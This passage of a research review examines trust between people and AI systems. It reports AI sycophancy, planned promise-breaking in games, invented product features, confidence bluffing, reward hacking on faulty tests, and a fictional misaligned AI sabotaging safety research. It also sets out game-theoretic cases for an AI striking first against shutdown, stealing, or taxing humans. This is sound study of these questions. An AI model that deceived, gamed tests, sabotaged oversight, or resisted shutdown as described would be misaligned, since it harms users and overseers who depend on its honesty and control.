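Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false suggestion or answers that correct it. They gave several reward models 64 answers of each kind to each of many questions containing such a suggestion. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing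 answers had scored higher and decreased on the others.

They also worked out how large a penalty for agreeing with false claims must be to stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the invented example, the smallest such penalty is 1, which leaves the model agreeing with 20 per cent of mistakes, as it did at the start. To apply the penalty, developers need a program that reliably detects this agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the program's errors.

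Other findings suggest that much sycophancy does not come from approval ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. These models are trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then on preferences between answers. By the end of the imitation stage, they already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a final stage that bases rewards on a program's check of the answers, not on anyone's approval.

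These models were small, and many of the example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training, so approval may still have affected the small models indirectly.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable person. Some of this is a sensible use of evidence. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason arose mostly in later training. When the user named an alternative, most models that had been through this later training gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. A model weighing the objection as evidence should have kept the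 firm answers more often. But the later training included imitation as well as learning from preferences, so approval is only one possible cause.

It also matters whose approval developers use. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in which people chose between answers. They found only a weak preference for validating answers, and it was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to a public website for comparing models favoured the more validating answer by 23 percentage points. On such claims, annotators from five countries, in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, favoured the less validating answer by 2 points. This gives some support to Chen's idea of choosing and weighting raters carefully.

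AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and some of the rules rewarded answers that validated the user's views. For each of 20 values, they trained a small model on rules that emphasised the value and, separately, on rules that favoured its opposite. The rules that emphasised the value led to more unwarranted agreement in every case, by about 3 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

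The same researchers found that a short profile of the user, placed just before her question, raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with about 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 per cent from those who seemed open to it. So current models do respond to the person relying on them, but they seem to respond to what she would like to hear and not, like Pettit's trustee, to her reliance.

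Together, the studies make it unlikely that ratings are the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in small open models. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since the company claimed only that user feedback had strengthened an existing tendency. Replacing opinions with automatic tests does not remove the problem, because models can game those too. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Anthropic researchers studied a model that gamed its rewards in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

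### What keeps people honest

People who seek esteem also deceive others to get or keep it. Job candidates flatter interviewers, and Pettit's assistant could hide a theft. A defender of Chen can fairly ask why we should expect more of a machine.

Part of the answer is that people can correct their opinions of someone. If the shopkeeper discovers the theft a year later, she will think less of the assistant and probably tell others. A thumbs-up can stay in the training data even after the advice it rewarded has turned out badly. A human flatterer also has to win people over mostly one at a time, and some of them know him well. In training, raters, or a program that imitates them, score a vast number of answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. This can produce flattery without anyone intending to deceive.

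People also tend to have motives other than the desire for esteem. Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise from the desire to be worthy of it. Chen's reward counts deserved and undeserved ratings alike. A system trained on it might still acquire something like Smith's second desire if honest work usually earned good ratings, but its developers could not tell from the ratings alone whether it had.

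Developers could add some of the missing checks by waiting to collect ratings until borrowers had repaid or defaulted, and by having someone investigate a sample of the rejected applications. The confident explanation in the invented example would then lose its advantage. But if the ratings tracked accuracy that closely, developers could reward accuracy directly and leave esteem out. Esteem would add most where nobody can measure good work, as when the woman's agent has enough money to pay only one of two bills. But a plausible explanation is also most likely to mislead a rater in those cases.

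Chen allowed for a more cautious version of his view, in which we ask the developers, companies and users around an AI system to be trustworthy, rather than the system itself. Pettit's mechanism is more likely to work on them. OpenAI had a reputation to lose, which may partly explain why it withdrew the GPT-4o update so quickly and published two accounts of its mistake. But wanting to please its users had also led it to release the update.

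## Incentives for AI systems from 2024: rights, payments and deals

Chen hoped to make AI systems trustworthy by shaping what they want. Since 2024, other researchers have asked how, if this fails, people could still make honest dealing worthwhile for a misaligned AI by giving it legal rights, payments or a share in future trade. The idea is close to Hardin's view that people are often trustworthy because they want to keep a profitable relationship. These researchers do not make that comparison themselves, and they argue from game theory and economics rather than from theories of trust. Their proposals also require the AI to trust people to honour the deals it accepts.

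### Conflict by default

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most developed proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which first circulated in 2024. It concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are roughly as capable as humans, so that either side could win a fight.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The developer would gain by switching the old system off, and the police and courts would support the developer. The AI can foresee this, and because it cannot achieve its goals once it is off, it has a reason to strike first. People can foresee that too.

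Salib and Goldstein treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own aims. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 in peace. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation, including some in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case.

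They reject two simpler remedies. One is to threaten the AI with punishment, which adds nothing if the AI already expects people to switch it off. The other is to give it a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right limits how far people can exploit an obedient AI, leaving it with 1,500 and them with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would get it 1,000, and people still do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 for themselves. Respecting the right also leaves people worse off each time than violating it would, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it sooner or later.

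### Why contracts might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrongfully harm them, as corporations already can. An AI that wanted computing power for its own project could design a vaccine in exchange for it. The AI could keep what it earned and sue a buyer who didn't pay. The right to sue for harm (a tort claim) would protect it from people who would rather destroy it than pay it.

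The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small sales. In the model, each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, while a successful surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000. An attack ends all trade, but sales can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than 5,000.

Even then, both peace and conflict are stable outcomes, because each side does best to trade if it expects trade and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, to signal that people intend to cooperate. They would withhold rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement, which an AI could use to gain strength quickly or in secret.

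As evidence that trade discourages violence, they cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings give limited support to the proposal, because Hindus and Muslims in a trading city share many needs besides commerce, which humans and AI systems may not, and neither group can copy itself quickly, as an AI system might.

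### How patient must the AI be?

The figure of 1,667 sales was calculated without discounting, which determined whether honesty was the better choice in the repeated trust game. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally increase the number of sales needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. Let R be the gain from each round of cooperation, and T the one-time gain from cheating, after which all trade stops. As in the trust game, the whole stream of gains is worth R/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, which means δ ≥ 1 − R/T.

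If T is 1,000 times R, δ must be at least 0.999. In Salib and Goldstein's example, R is 3 and T is 5,000, so δ must be at least 0.9994. If δ is only 0.999, even an endless series of sales is worth only 3,000, so the AI does better to attack.

This is more demanding when the two sides trade less often. If they trade daily, an AI with a δ of 0.999 values a benefit a year away at about 69 per cent of the same benefit today. If they trade once a year, it has to value a benefit a century away at about 90 per cent, and few people are that patient.

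Growth makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the gain from each sale rises by 0.1 per cent a round, the whole stream of gains is worth about 3 million at a δ of 0.999. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to make both sides much richer, so they could reasonably give this reply. But an attacker also has more to gain in a richer world, and T may grow as fast as R.

Expected replacement, by contrast, weakens the incentive to cooperate. Suppose that in each round a newer model takes over with probability h, after which the present model gains nothing from trade. Because the present model may not be there for later rounds, its effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). If the two sides trade daily and the company replaces its models after 180 days on average, h is about 1/180. Even an AI with perfect patience (δ = 1) then has an effective factor of about 0.994, and it will cooperate only if cheating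 would bring it no more than 180 times the daily gain, far short of 1,000 times. A known retirement date is worse, since it puts the AI in the position of Hardin's Trifonov once the colonel had lost his post.

The proposed rights would help here, since a company could no longer delete an AI whenever it liked, but they would not guarantee the AI any customers once a better model was on sale. Replacement might also matter less to an AI that cared about some result in the world and expected its successor to pursue it. The calculation applies only to an AI that weighs future gains when it acts, not to one that keeps its bargains out of a habit formed during reinforcement learning.

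### When people have little to sell

Trade also requires people to have something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems will probably become more efficient than people at every task they value, but that trade could still continue because of comparative advantage. They describe a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

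This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people can live without advanced chips. If it is short of energy instead, it would do better to let people starve, since they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein also concede that giving an AI rights would not restrain it if it could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

Rights could even help an AI reach that point, if it traded peacefully for years and spent its earnings on becoming stronger. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI would have to disclose how it uses computing power and could not improve itself without human oversight. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it from breaking these duties. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people keep a way to deter an attack, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced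 chips if an AI seized power.

### Bargaining with a stronger party

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about very powerful systems. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI would rather buy than steal and be punished, so it buys if people would carry out their threat. They will if they lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it go. If they would lose 10 by letting it go and 4 by punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys. If punishing it means shutting down a power grid they need, and they would lose 15, the AI can safely steal.

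Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If people can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less. If they cannot leave, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who have lost everything produce less afterwards. Suppose it can either seize 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or take 40 every year. Taxing is better for it if δ is above two thirds. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance, if people would otherwise produce only what they needed for themselves.

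Patience also matters here, and Thompson expects a digital AI to be very patient because backups free it from any natural lifespan. This is reasonable for an AI that nobody can replace, but less so for current AI models, because a backup earns nothing unless someone runs it. Some safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems that care only about the near future, to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns against this because, in this model, such a system would be more likely to take everything at once.

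An AI that taxes people still profits from their work. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) considers what happens as that profit disappears. Mohseni defines mutualism as a relationship in which both sides are better off than they would be without each other, which for people means better off than before AI. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people gives them a share only because it would produce less without their cooperation, and it never gives them more than that cooperation is worth.

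Suppose new technology makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. An AI that would lose 40 per cent of its output without people can leave them a quarter of the resources and still be better off than without them, but an AI that would lose only 10 per cent cannot. People could make up the difference if they could destroy another 20 per cent of what the AI could produce, but it would then be better off if they did not exist, which Mohseni does not count as mutualism. Even an AI that depends heavily on people may leave them worse off than before if its bargaining position is strong enough.

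Mohseni assumes that more capable AI systems will need people less, and that people will be able to do them less damage relative to what they produce. It follows that people eventually keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them. Once the AI is fully independent, the weight it gives to human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least

κx / (κx + b),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources, x is the share people need, and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x at a quarter, the weight must be at least 0.80 when κ is 10, and 0.975 when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units chosen, but the minimum approaches 1 as long as the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing faster than people's needs shrink.

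Caring systems may also lose out to uncaring ones. If AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave people nothing will spread faster unless someone penalises them. If caring systems leave people 20 per cent of their resources and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, the penalty must take at least 40 per cent of an offender's resources to stop uncaring systems from spreading faster.

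Mohseni argues against Salib and Goldstein that legal rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than defecting. Salib and Goldstein had already conceded this, so the disagreement is about comparative advantage. Mohseni points out that comparative advantage implies only that people add something to what an AI produces. Their contribution may be worth less than they need to live well, and if millions of people can maintain servers, competition among them will drive down what the AI pays. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

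The argument depends on its assumptions. Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people own, people would keep their old standard of living even without leverage. But the model shows that gains from trade are not enough by themselves to protect the weaker side. Mohseni concludes that human leverage gives people time, and recommends building ways to hold AI systems to future terms while people can still halt development.

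### Paying an early system to cooperate

One way to use that time is to make a deal with a misaligned AI before it becomes dangerous. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a fictional example. In March 2028, a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q works in a leading AI company. It is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does its job, though it secretly sabotages some safety research. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, a more capable model that is also misaligned and eventually takes over. CoCo-Q may gain nothing from the takeover, because CoCo-R could well have different goals. CoCo-Q might have done better by selling its knowledge to the company.

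In the proposed deal, the company gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI demonstrates that it is misaligned, stops its sabotage and reports any security flaws it has found. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept to the deal. Redwood Research intends the deal for systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

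These systems are more willing to make deals when they expect to be replaced, although they then have less incentive to keep trading honestly. An AI that will soon be obsolete has little to gain by waiting for a better chance, and a foundation can hold its payment even after the model is replaced.

For a deal to work, the AI must want something that money can buy and that people are willing to provide. It also has to keep the deal in conversations where it doesn't remember making it. Redwood Research would try to ensure this by training it on documents about the agreement. Some of what the AI promises is hard to check. Engineers can confirm a reported security flaw the same day, but they may not know for years whether the sabotage has stopped. The delayed payment is supposed to help, because the AI collects it only if people are still in control.

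### Why should the AI believe the offer?

An AI considering such a deal is in a weak position. Its developers control what it sees and remembers, and they regularly test models in invented situations, so an offer of money for admitting that it is misaligned may be another test. The AI cannot enforce a contract under present law. Once it has confessed, the company has what it wanted, and the AI may not remember the conversation.

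Redwood Research suggests that a higher offer can make up for some of an AI's doubt that it will be paid, but that an implausibly high offer may create more doubt. For example, if the AI expects to lose 100 by confessing and sees a one-in-four chance of being paid, the company must offer at least 400. But if an offer that large makes the AI lower its estimate to one in ten, the offer is worth only 40 to it.

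A later proposal, Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, aims to make some human statements believable without giving up the tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the proposal into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would choose a pair of markers, called honesty tags, and promise not to deliberately deceive its models in any text between the tags. It would filter the tags out of users' messages, and a compliance officer would review every known use each quarter. Tagged falsehoods would be allowed only in the text from which a model first learns and in tests of certain models that the company has trained not to rely on the tags.

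Outside the tags, the company could still invent test situations, but it would not make a false offer of cooperation to a model that did not know about the policy. It would also aim to compensate AI systems for harm they suffered by helping it, especially if it had deceived them. To make this possible, it would keep the stored numbers that make up each model it deployed. Compensation is only a statement of intent in the draft, because Forethought has not worked out the details.

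According to the draft, weak commitments would achieve little, but a company that made strong ones and then broke them would damage the trust it was trying to create. By Hawley's standard, being trustworthy includes being careful not to make commitments one may be unable to keep. A company can commit its own money and staff, for example, but it can't guarantee that a future government won't seize the foundation's funds.

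A harder problem is that the AI may be unable to tell whether the policy is real, since it would learn about it mainly from training data that the company selected. Forethought proposes that the company include internal records of how staff apply the policy and leave in evidence of violations, and hopes that advanced models could tell real discussions from invented ones. In principle, a company that cheated one model would then lose its reputation with later ones, much as Abun ben Zedaka lost his when word of his embezzlement spread among the Maghribi traders. But here the company controls the information that reaches later models and could alter it. It resembles Farrell's ruler, whose promises nobody believes because nobody can punish him. Outside inspectors, or trustees who could sue on the AI's behalf, would give the AI better reasons for trust than the company's own tags.

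### Encapsulated interest or deterrence?

On Hardin's theory, these incentives would make an AI trustworthy only if they led it to give weight to people's interests because it wanted its relationship with them to continue. Some of the incentives plainly would not do this. An AI that delivers a vaccine because the buyer could sue, or buys zinc instead of stealing it because people would punish theft, is responding to what Cook, Hardin and Levi regarded as substitutes for trust. A threat to destroy chip production is even more like the threat made by Hardin's gunman, who can be sure of obedience without trusting anyone.

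The wider peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for is nearer to encapsulated interest, because no court could enforce it. The AI refrains from attacking partly because a war would harm it, which is deterrence, and partly because it wants to keep trading. An AI that sold designs to a hospital year after year would have the same reason as Hardin's plumber to find out what its customer needed. But the model treats humanity as a single player. A retired man with nothing to sell would be more like the baker next door to the jeweller, who is safe only while the guard has the jeweller's shop to protect.

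Thompson describes the taxing AI as having an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, a term from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. The term sounds like Hardin's "encapsulated interest" but requires much less. A beekeeper wants healthy bees and leaves them enough honey to survive the winter, but takes the rest. Similarly, the taxing AI protects people's ability to produce but overrides their other interests whenever it benefits from doing so.

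A deal with an early AI need not involve a continuing relationship. The AI behaves well to collect a payment, as a tenant might keep a flat clean to get the deposit back. That can be a good reason to rely on the AI, but on Hardin's theory it is trustworthy only if it also wants the relationship to continue.

The woman's bill-paying agent could have the plumber's reason to stay honest if it kept part of her monthly fee and had some use for the money. But if its developer replaced it after six months on average, even a perfectly patient agent would have that reason only if it could steal no more than six times what it earned from her each month. If her account held a thousand times that amount, she would be safer with a low spending limit than with an agent that had the right to own property.

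## Experiments with language models: promises, reputation and being trusted

A deal with a misaligned AI is worth making only if the AI keeps agreements, or at least weighs future gains against what it could gain by cheating. Experiments on current language models give some evidence about whether they do either, and a little about how being trusted affects them. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use small economic games played for points. The researchers seldom had the theories of Hardin, Pettit or Hawley in mind, but their results bear on all three.

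### Promises after a private plan

To apply Hawley's theory, one needs to know whether models do what they have told others they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then secretly chose its action. Afterwards, all the agents saw what each had done. Each group ran on one or two of three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers ran 126 combinations of game and group 20 times each, for a total of about 126,000 decisions.

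One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows why an agent might lie. Five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner ends up with 5 − 2 = 3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises from 10 to 16 and each share from 2 to 3.2. That diner then gets 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, while the others drop to 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. If all five switch, each gets only 10 − 8 = 2. A diner can therefore gain by announcing the cheap dish, in the hope that others will order it, and then ordering the expensive one.

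Agents broke their word much more often in some games than in others. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 per cent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3 per cent in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the smallest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses heavily unless somebody accepts a small loss. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 per cent in a game about overfishing to 98.6 per cent in one about a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the players go.

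Most of the breaches were planned. In the conditions with the most broken promises, over 90 per cent of breaches followed a private plan to announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5 per cent planned. These figures rely on the plans the models wrote when asked, and those plans may not have produced their choices. The researchers also used separate questions to ask each agent what it intended to do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

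Some models became more honest over the ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its word every time in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent of the time in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent of the time after that. In a game about paying into a shared pool, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke their word nearly every time at the start and about 10 per cent of the time or less by the end. But GPT-5.2 broke its word more than 90 per cent of the time throughout the Diner's Dilemma, and in the Volunteer's Dilemma its rate rose from 10 per cent to more than a third by the fifth round.

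Keeping promises did not always make the agents more cooperative. In groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, both models began the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. The trust scores they gave each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, although everyone still earned 2 points a round. On Hawley's account, they had arguably become more trustworthy, since one way to do so is to stop making promises one won't keep.

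Groups made up entirely of Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish but ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points each. But a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced it, as if their announcements were binding, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive one anyway. Hawley suggested that distrust can grow out of mismatched expectations, and these models seem to have had different expectations about how far an announcement could be relied on.

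It is doubtful whether the announcements were commitments. A poker player who bluffs breaks no promise, because everyone at the table knows that bluffing is part of the game. Shi and colleagues told each agent to make strategic decisions that would maximise its own outcome, and did not penalise it for going back on an announcement. An agent that misled the other players was therefore doing what the experimenters had asked. A human employee in that position would have commitments to both her employer and the people she was dealing with. The experiment does not show what a model would do if its instructions left it to choose whether to keep to its announcement.

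A companion experiment is even less like real promising. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models that it had announced an action and asked what it would actually do in a game played once. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 per cent for a small Qwen model to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Models broke the promise 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. In their written reasoning, the models mostly did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise.

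The researchers argue that a model that breaks promises assigned to it would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow, because people feel less bound by promises that someone else made in their name. The difference between 72.9 and 38.4 per cent suggests that harm to others deterred the models more than the promise did.

### Does honesty increase when lying costs sales?

The test on Hardin's theory is whether a model behaves better when its own prospects depend on it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a simulated marketplace where thirty agents, each selling a real brand's products, wrote listings for six rounds. Each agent saw only some of a product's true features, so it could leave the listing sparse or make something up. The agents ran on four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling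 them to be honest did not help much. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false.

The marketplace could not check the claims, so it lowered a seller's rating when buyers complained. A lower rating meant fewer sales. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and misled buyers complain less about sellers with good ratings. To allow for both, the researchers set the penalty at

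c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where r is the seller's rating from 0 to 1, D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. They used a threshold τ of about 0.075 and a λ of about 3.6. With a complaint rate of 0.175, a seller with the lowest rating loses 0.1c and one with the highest loses 0.46c. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty.

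The penalty alone hardly changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note each time an agent's rating fell, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The agents went back to inventing features if the note disappeared once the rating recovered. When the note stayed, invention fell by about 60 percentage points in Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two models.

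Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents were protecting their sales and not simply obeying. A general reminder to reflect, given at the same moments, had almost no effect, which supports this conclusion. However, they also report that when the note appeared in every round, agents became honest even where lying had no penalty, so the note's wording may explain much of the effect. On the other hand, when the prompt only explained in every round that making things up leads to complaints and lost sales, the agents often wrote about correcting themselves but still invented about half of what they added.

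Hardin's plumber knows without being told that customers who are unhappy with his work stop calling, but these agents seem to have needed repeated reminders of the connection. A bad rating is therefore a weak incentive for them, at least when they have no memory of its consequences. The models were also fairly old by late 2026, and newer ones may make the connection without reminders.

Another experiment found a clearer response to incentives, but not one that helps the user. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model reported how confident it was about a task, and a simulated user then decided whether to hand the task over. The model earned a fee for every task it was given, whether or not it succeeded. In the main version, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest mistake.

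Suppose a hard task has a 20 per cent chance of success, and failure would cost the agent its next fee. If the agent gives the present fee weight w and the next one 1 − w, bluffing brings a gain of w and an expected loss of 0.8(1 − w), so it is profitable when w is above about 0.44. If the user trusts the agent enough to put one failure down to bad luck, the agent keeps its next fee, and bluffing is profitable whatever w is.

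The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed more often once the weight on the present fee passed the threshold, as a self-interested agent would. But it bluffed less than a purely self-interested agent would have, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. When she was certain to accept a confident report, the model estimated the chance at 68 per cent on average. With real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of success, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy nearly doubled, from about 10 to 19 percentage points.

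A user who believed the reports would lose 68 per cent of what she would have gained with an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if she knew how the agent behaved, because the reports would be false too often for her to use them to decide which tasks to hand over. Like Baier's negligent surgeon, an agent that bluffs can pass off its failures as honest error, and one with a good reputation can do so most easily.

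For reputation to deter cheating, others must also act on it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not significantly improve their results until the researchers explained how to use what they had learned. The explanation raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points.

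*CoopEval* (2026) compares repeated interaction and reputation with contracts and mediators as ways to keep models cooperating. According to Shi and colleagues, cooperation based on repeated interaction weakened in these experiments when partners changed, as Hardin would have expected.

### How much models return

The trust game offers a simple way to look for responsiveness, because we might expect a trustee that responds to being trusted to return a larger share when the trustor has risked more. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4, Claude and Bard with 82 women who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment. Both players started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the trustee could return any of the points they then held.

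The table gives their main results for models with no assigned personality. The last column comes from the repeated game.

| | Share returned, single game | Share returned, first of six rounds | Rise in share returned when the sender gives 10 percentage points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% | about 3 points |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 51% | none detectable |
| Claude | 23% | 21% | about 1 point |
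| Bard | 27% | 17% | about 0.3 points |

In a single game, the models were more generous than people, but they hardly responded to how much the sender had entrusted to them. In a version that could end at random after any round, Bard returned a smaller share when it received more. In the first of several rounds with the same partner, people returned twice as large a share as in a single game, whereas Claude returned a slightly smaller share and Bard's fell by more than a third.

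These results are mainly of historical interest because Ou and colleagues collected them between November 2023 and January 2024. The design is also a problem because they asked each model to play both sides, up to 30 games at a time. Nobody was trusting the model with anything, and its task was closer to writing a story about two players.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, studied 20 newer models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed a model five past exchanges, asked what share the receiver would return next, and used its answer to generate five new exchanges to show it. They repeated this 30 times, until the answers no longer depended on the starting exchanges. People return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount on average. GPT-4.1's final predictions came closest to the human pattern, and those of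 GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower.

An expectation about other players is not the same as trustworthiness. Yan and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1's expectations predicted what it returned when it played the receiver. The correlation was 0.82, but a baseline that assumed no particular expectation gave 0.79. Their method also treats the share returned as fixed whatever the amount sent, so it cannot show whether newer models respond to being entrusted with more.

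GPT-4.1's expectations did depend on the sender. They ranged from 30 to 45 per cent across a list of occupations and famous people, and were higher for senders described as warm. Jones would want a trustee to respond to the fact that someone is depending on it, and a disposition to repay likeable people is a poor substitute.

### Being trusted and being watched

A direct test of Pettit's theory would compare telling a model that someone is counting on it with giving it an equally urgent message that doesn't mention this. Nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence, from *The Confidence Game*, is discouraging. The model bluffed more often when the user had a higher opinion of its honesty, mainly because it expected her to be more likely to believe it. Arghal and colleagues set up the payments so that trust made bluffing more profitable, and a model with different instructions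 might respond differently. Even so, the model exploited the user's good opinion, whereas Pettit's theory predicts that it would try to live up to it.

Researchers have more often told models that someone is watching them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents about whether AI is conscious. In different debates, the agents read that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, that an automated system was, or that nobody was. Over a debate, the variety of their vocabulary rose by about 24 to 25 per cent with human monitors, 22 per cent with an automated one, and 18 per cent with an audience that was not evaluating them.

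This shows that a sentence about monitoring can change a model's style. The researchers did not measure whether the model becomes more honest or careful. Even the effect on vocabulary is hard to interpret, because message length also differed between conditions and longer texts repeat more words.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) instead altered models internally to make them more or less aware of being tested, with mixed effects on their behaviour. Models now often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in an experiment is weaker evidence of how they behave when they think they are unobserved.

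### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together as colleagues raise a different problem from the agents discussed so far, which deal with one another as players or as buyers and sellers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code designed only to pass that test.

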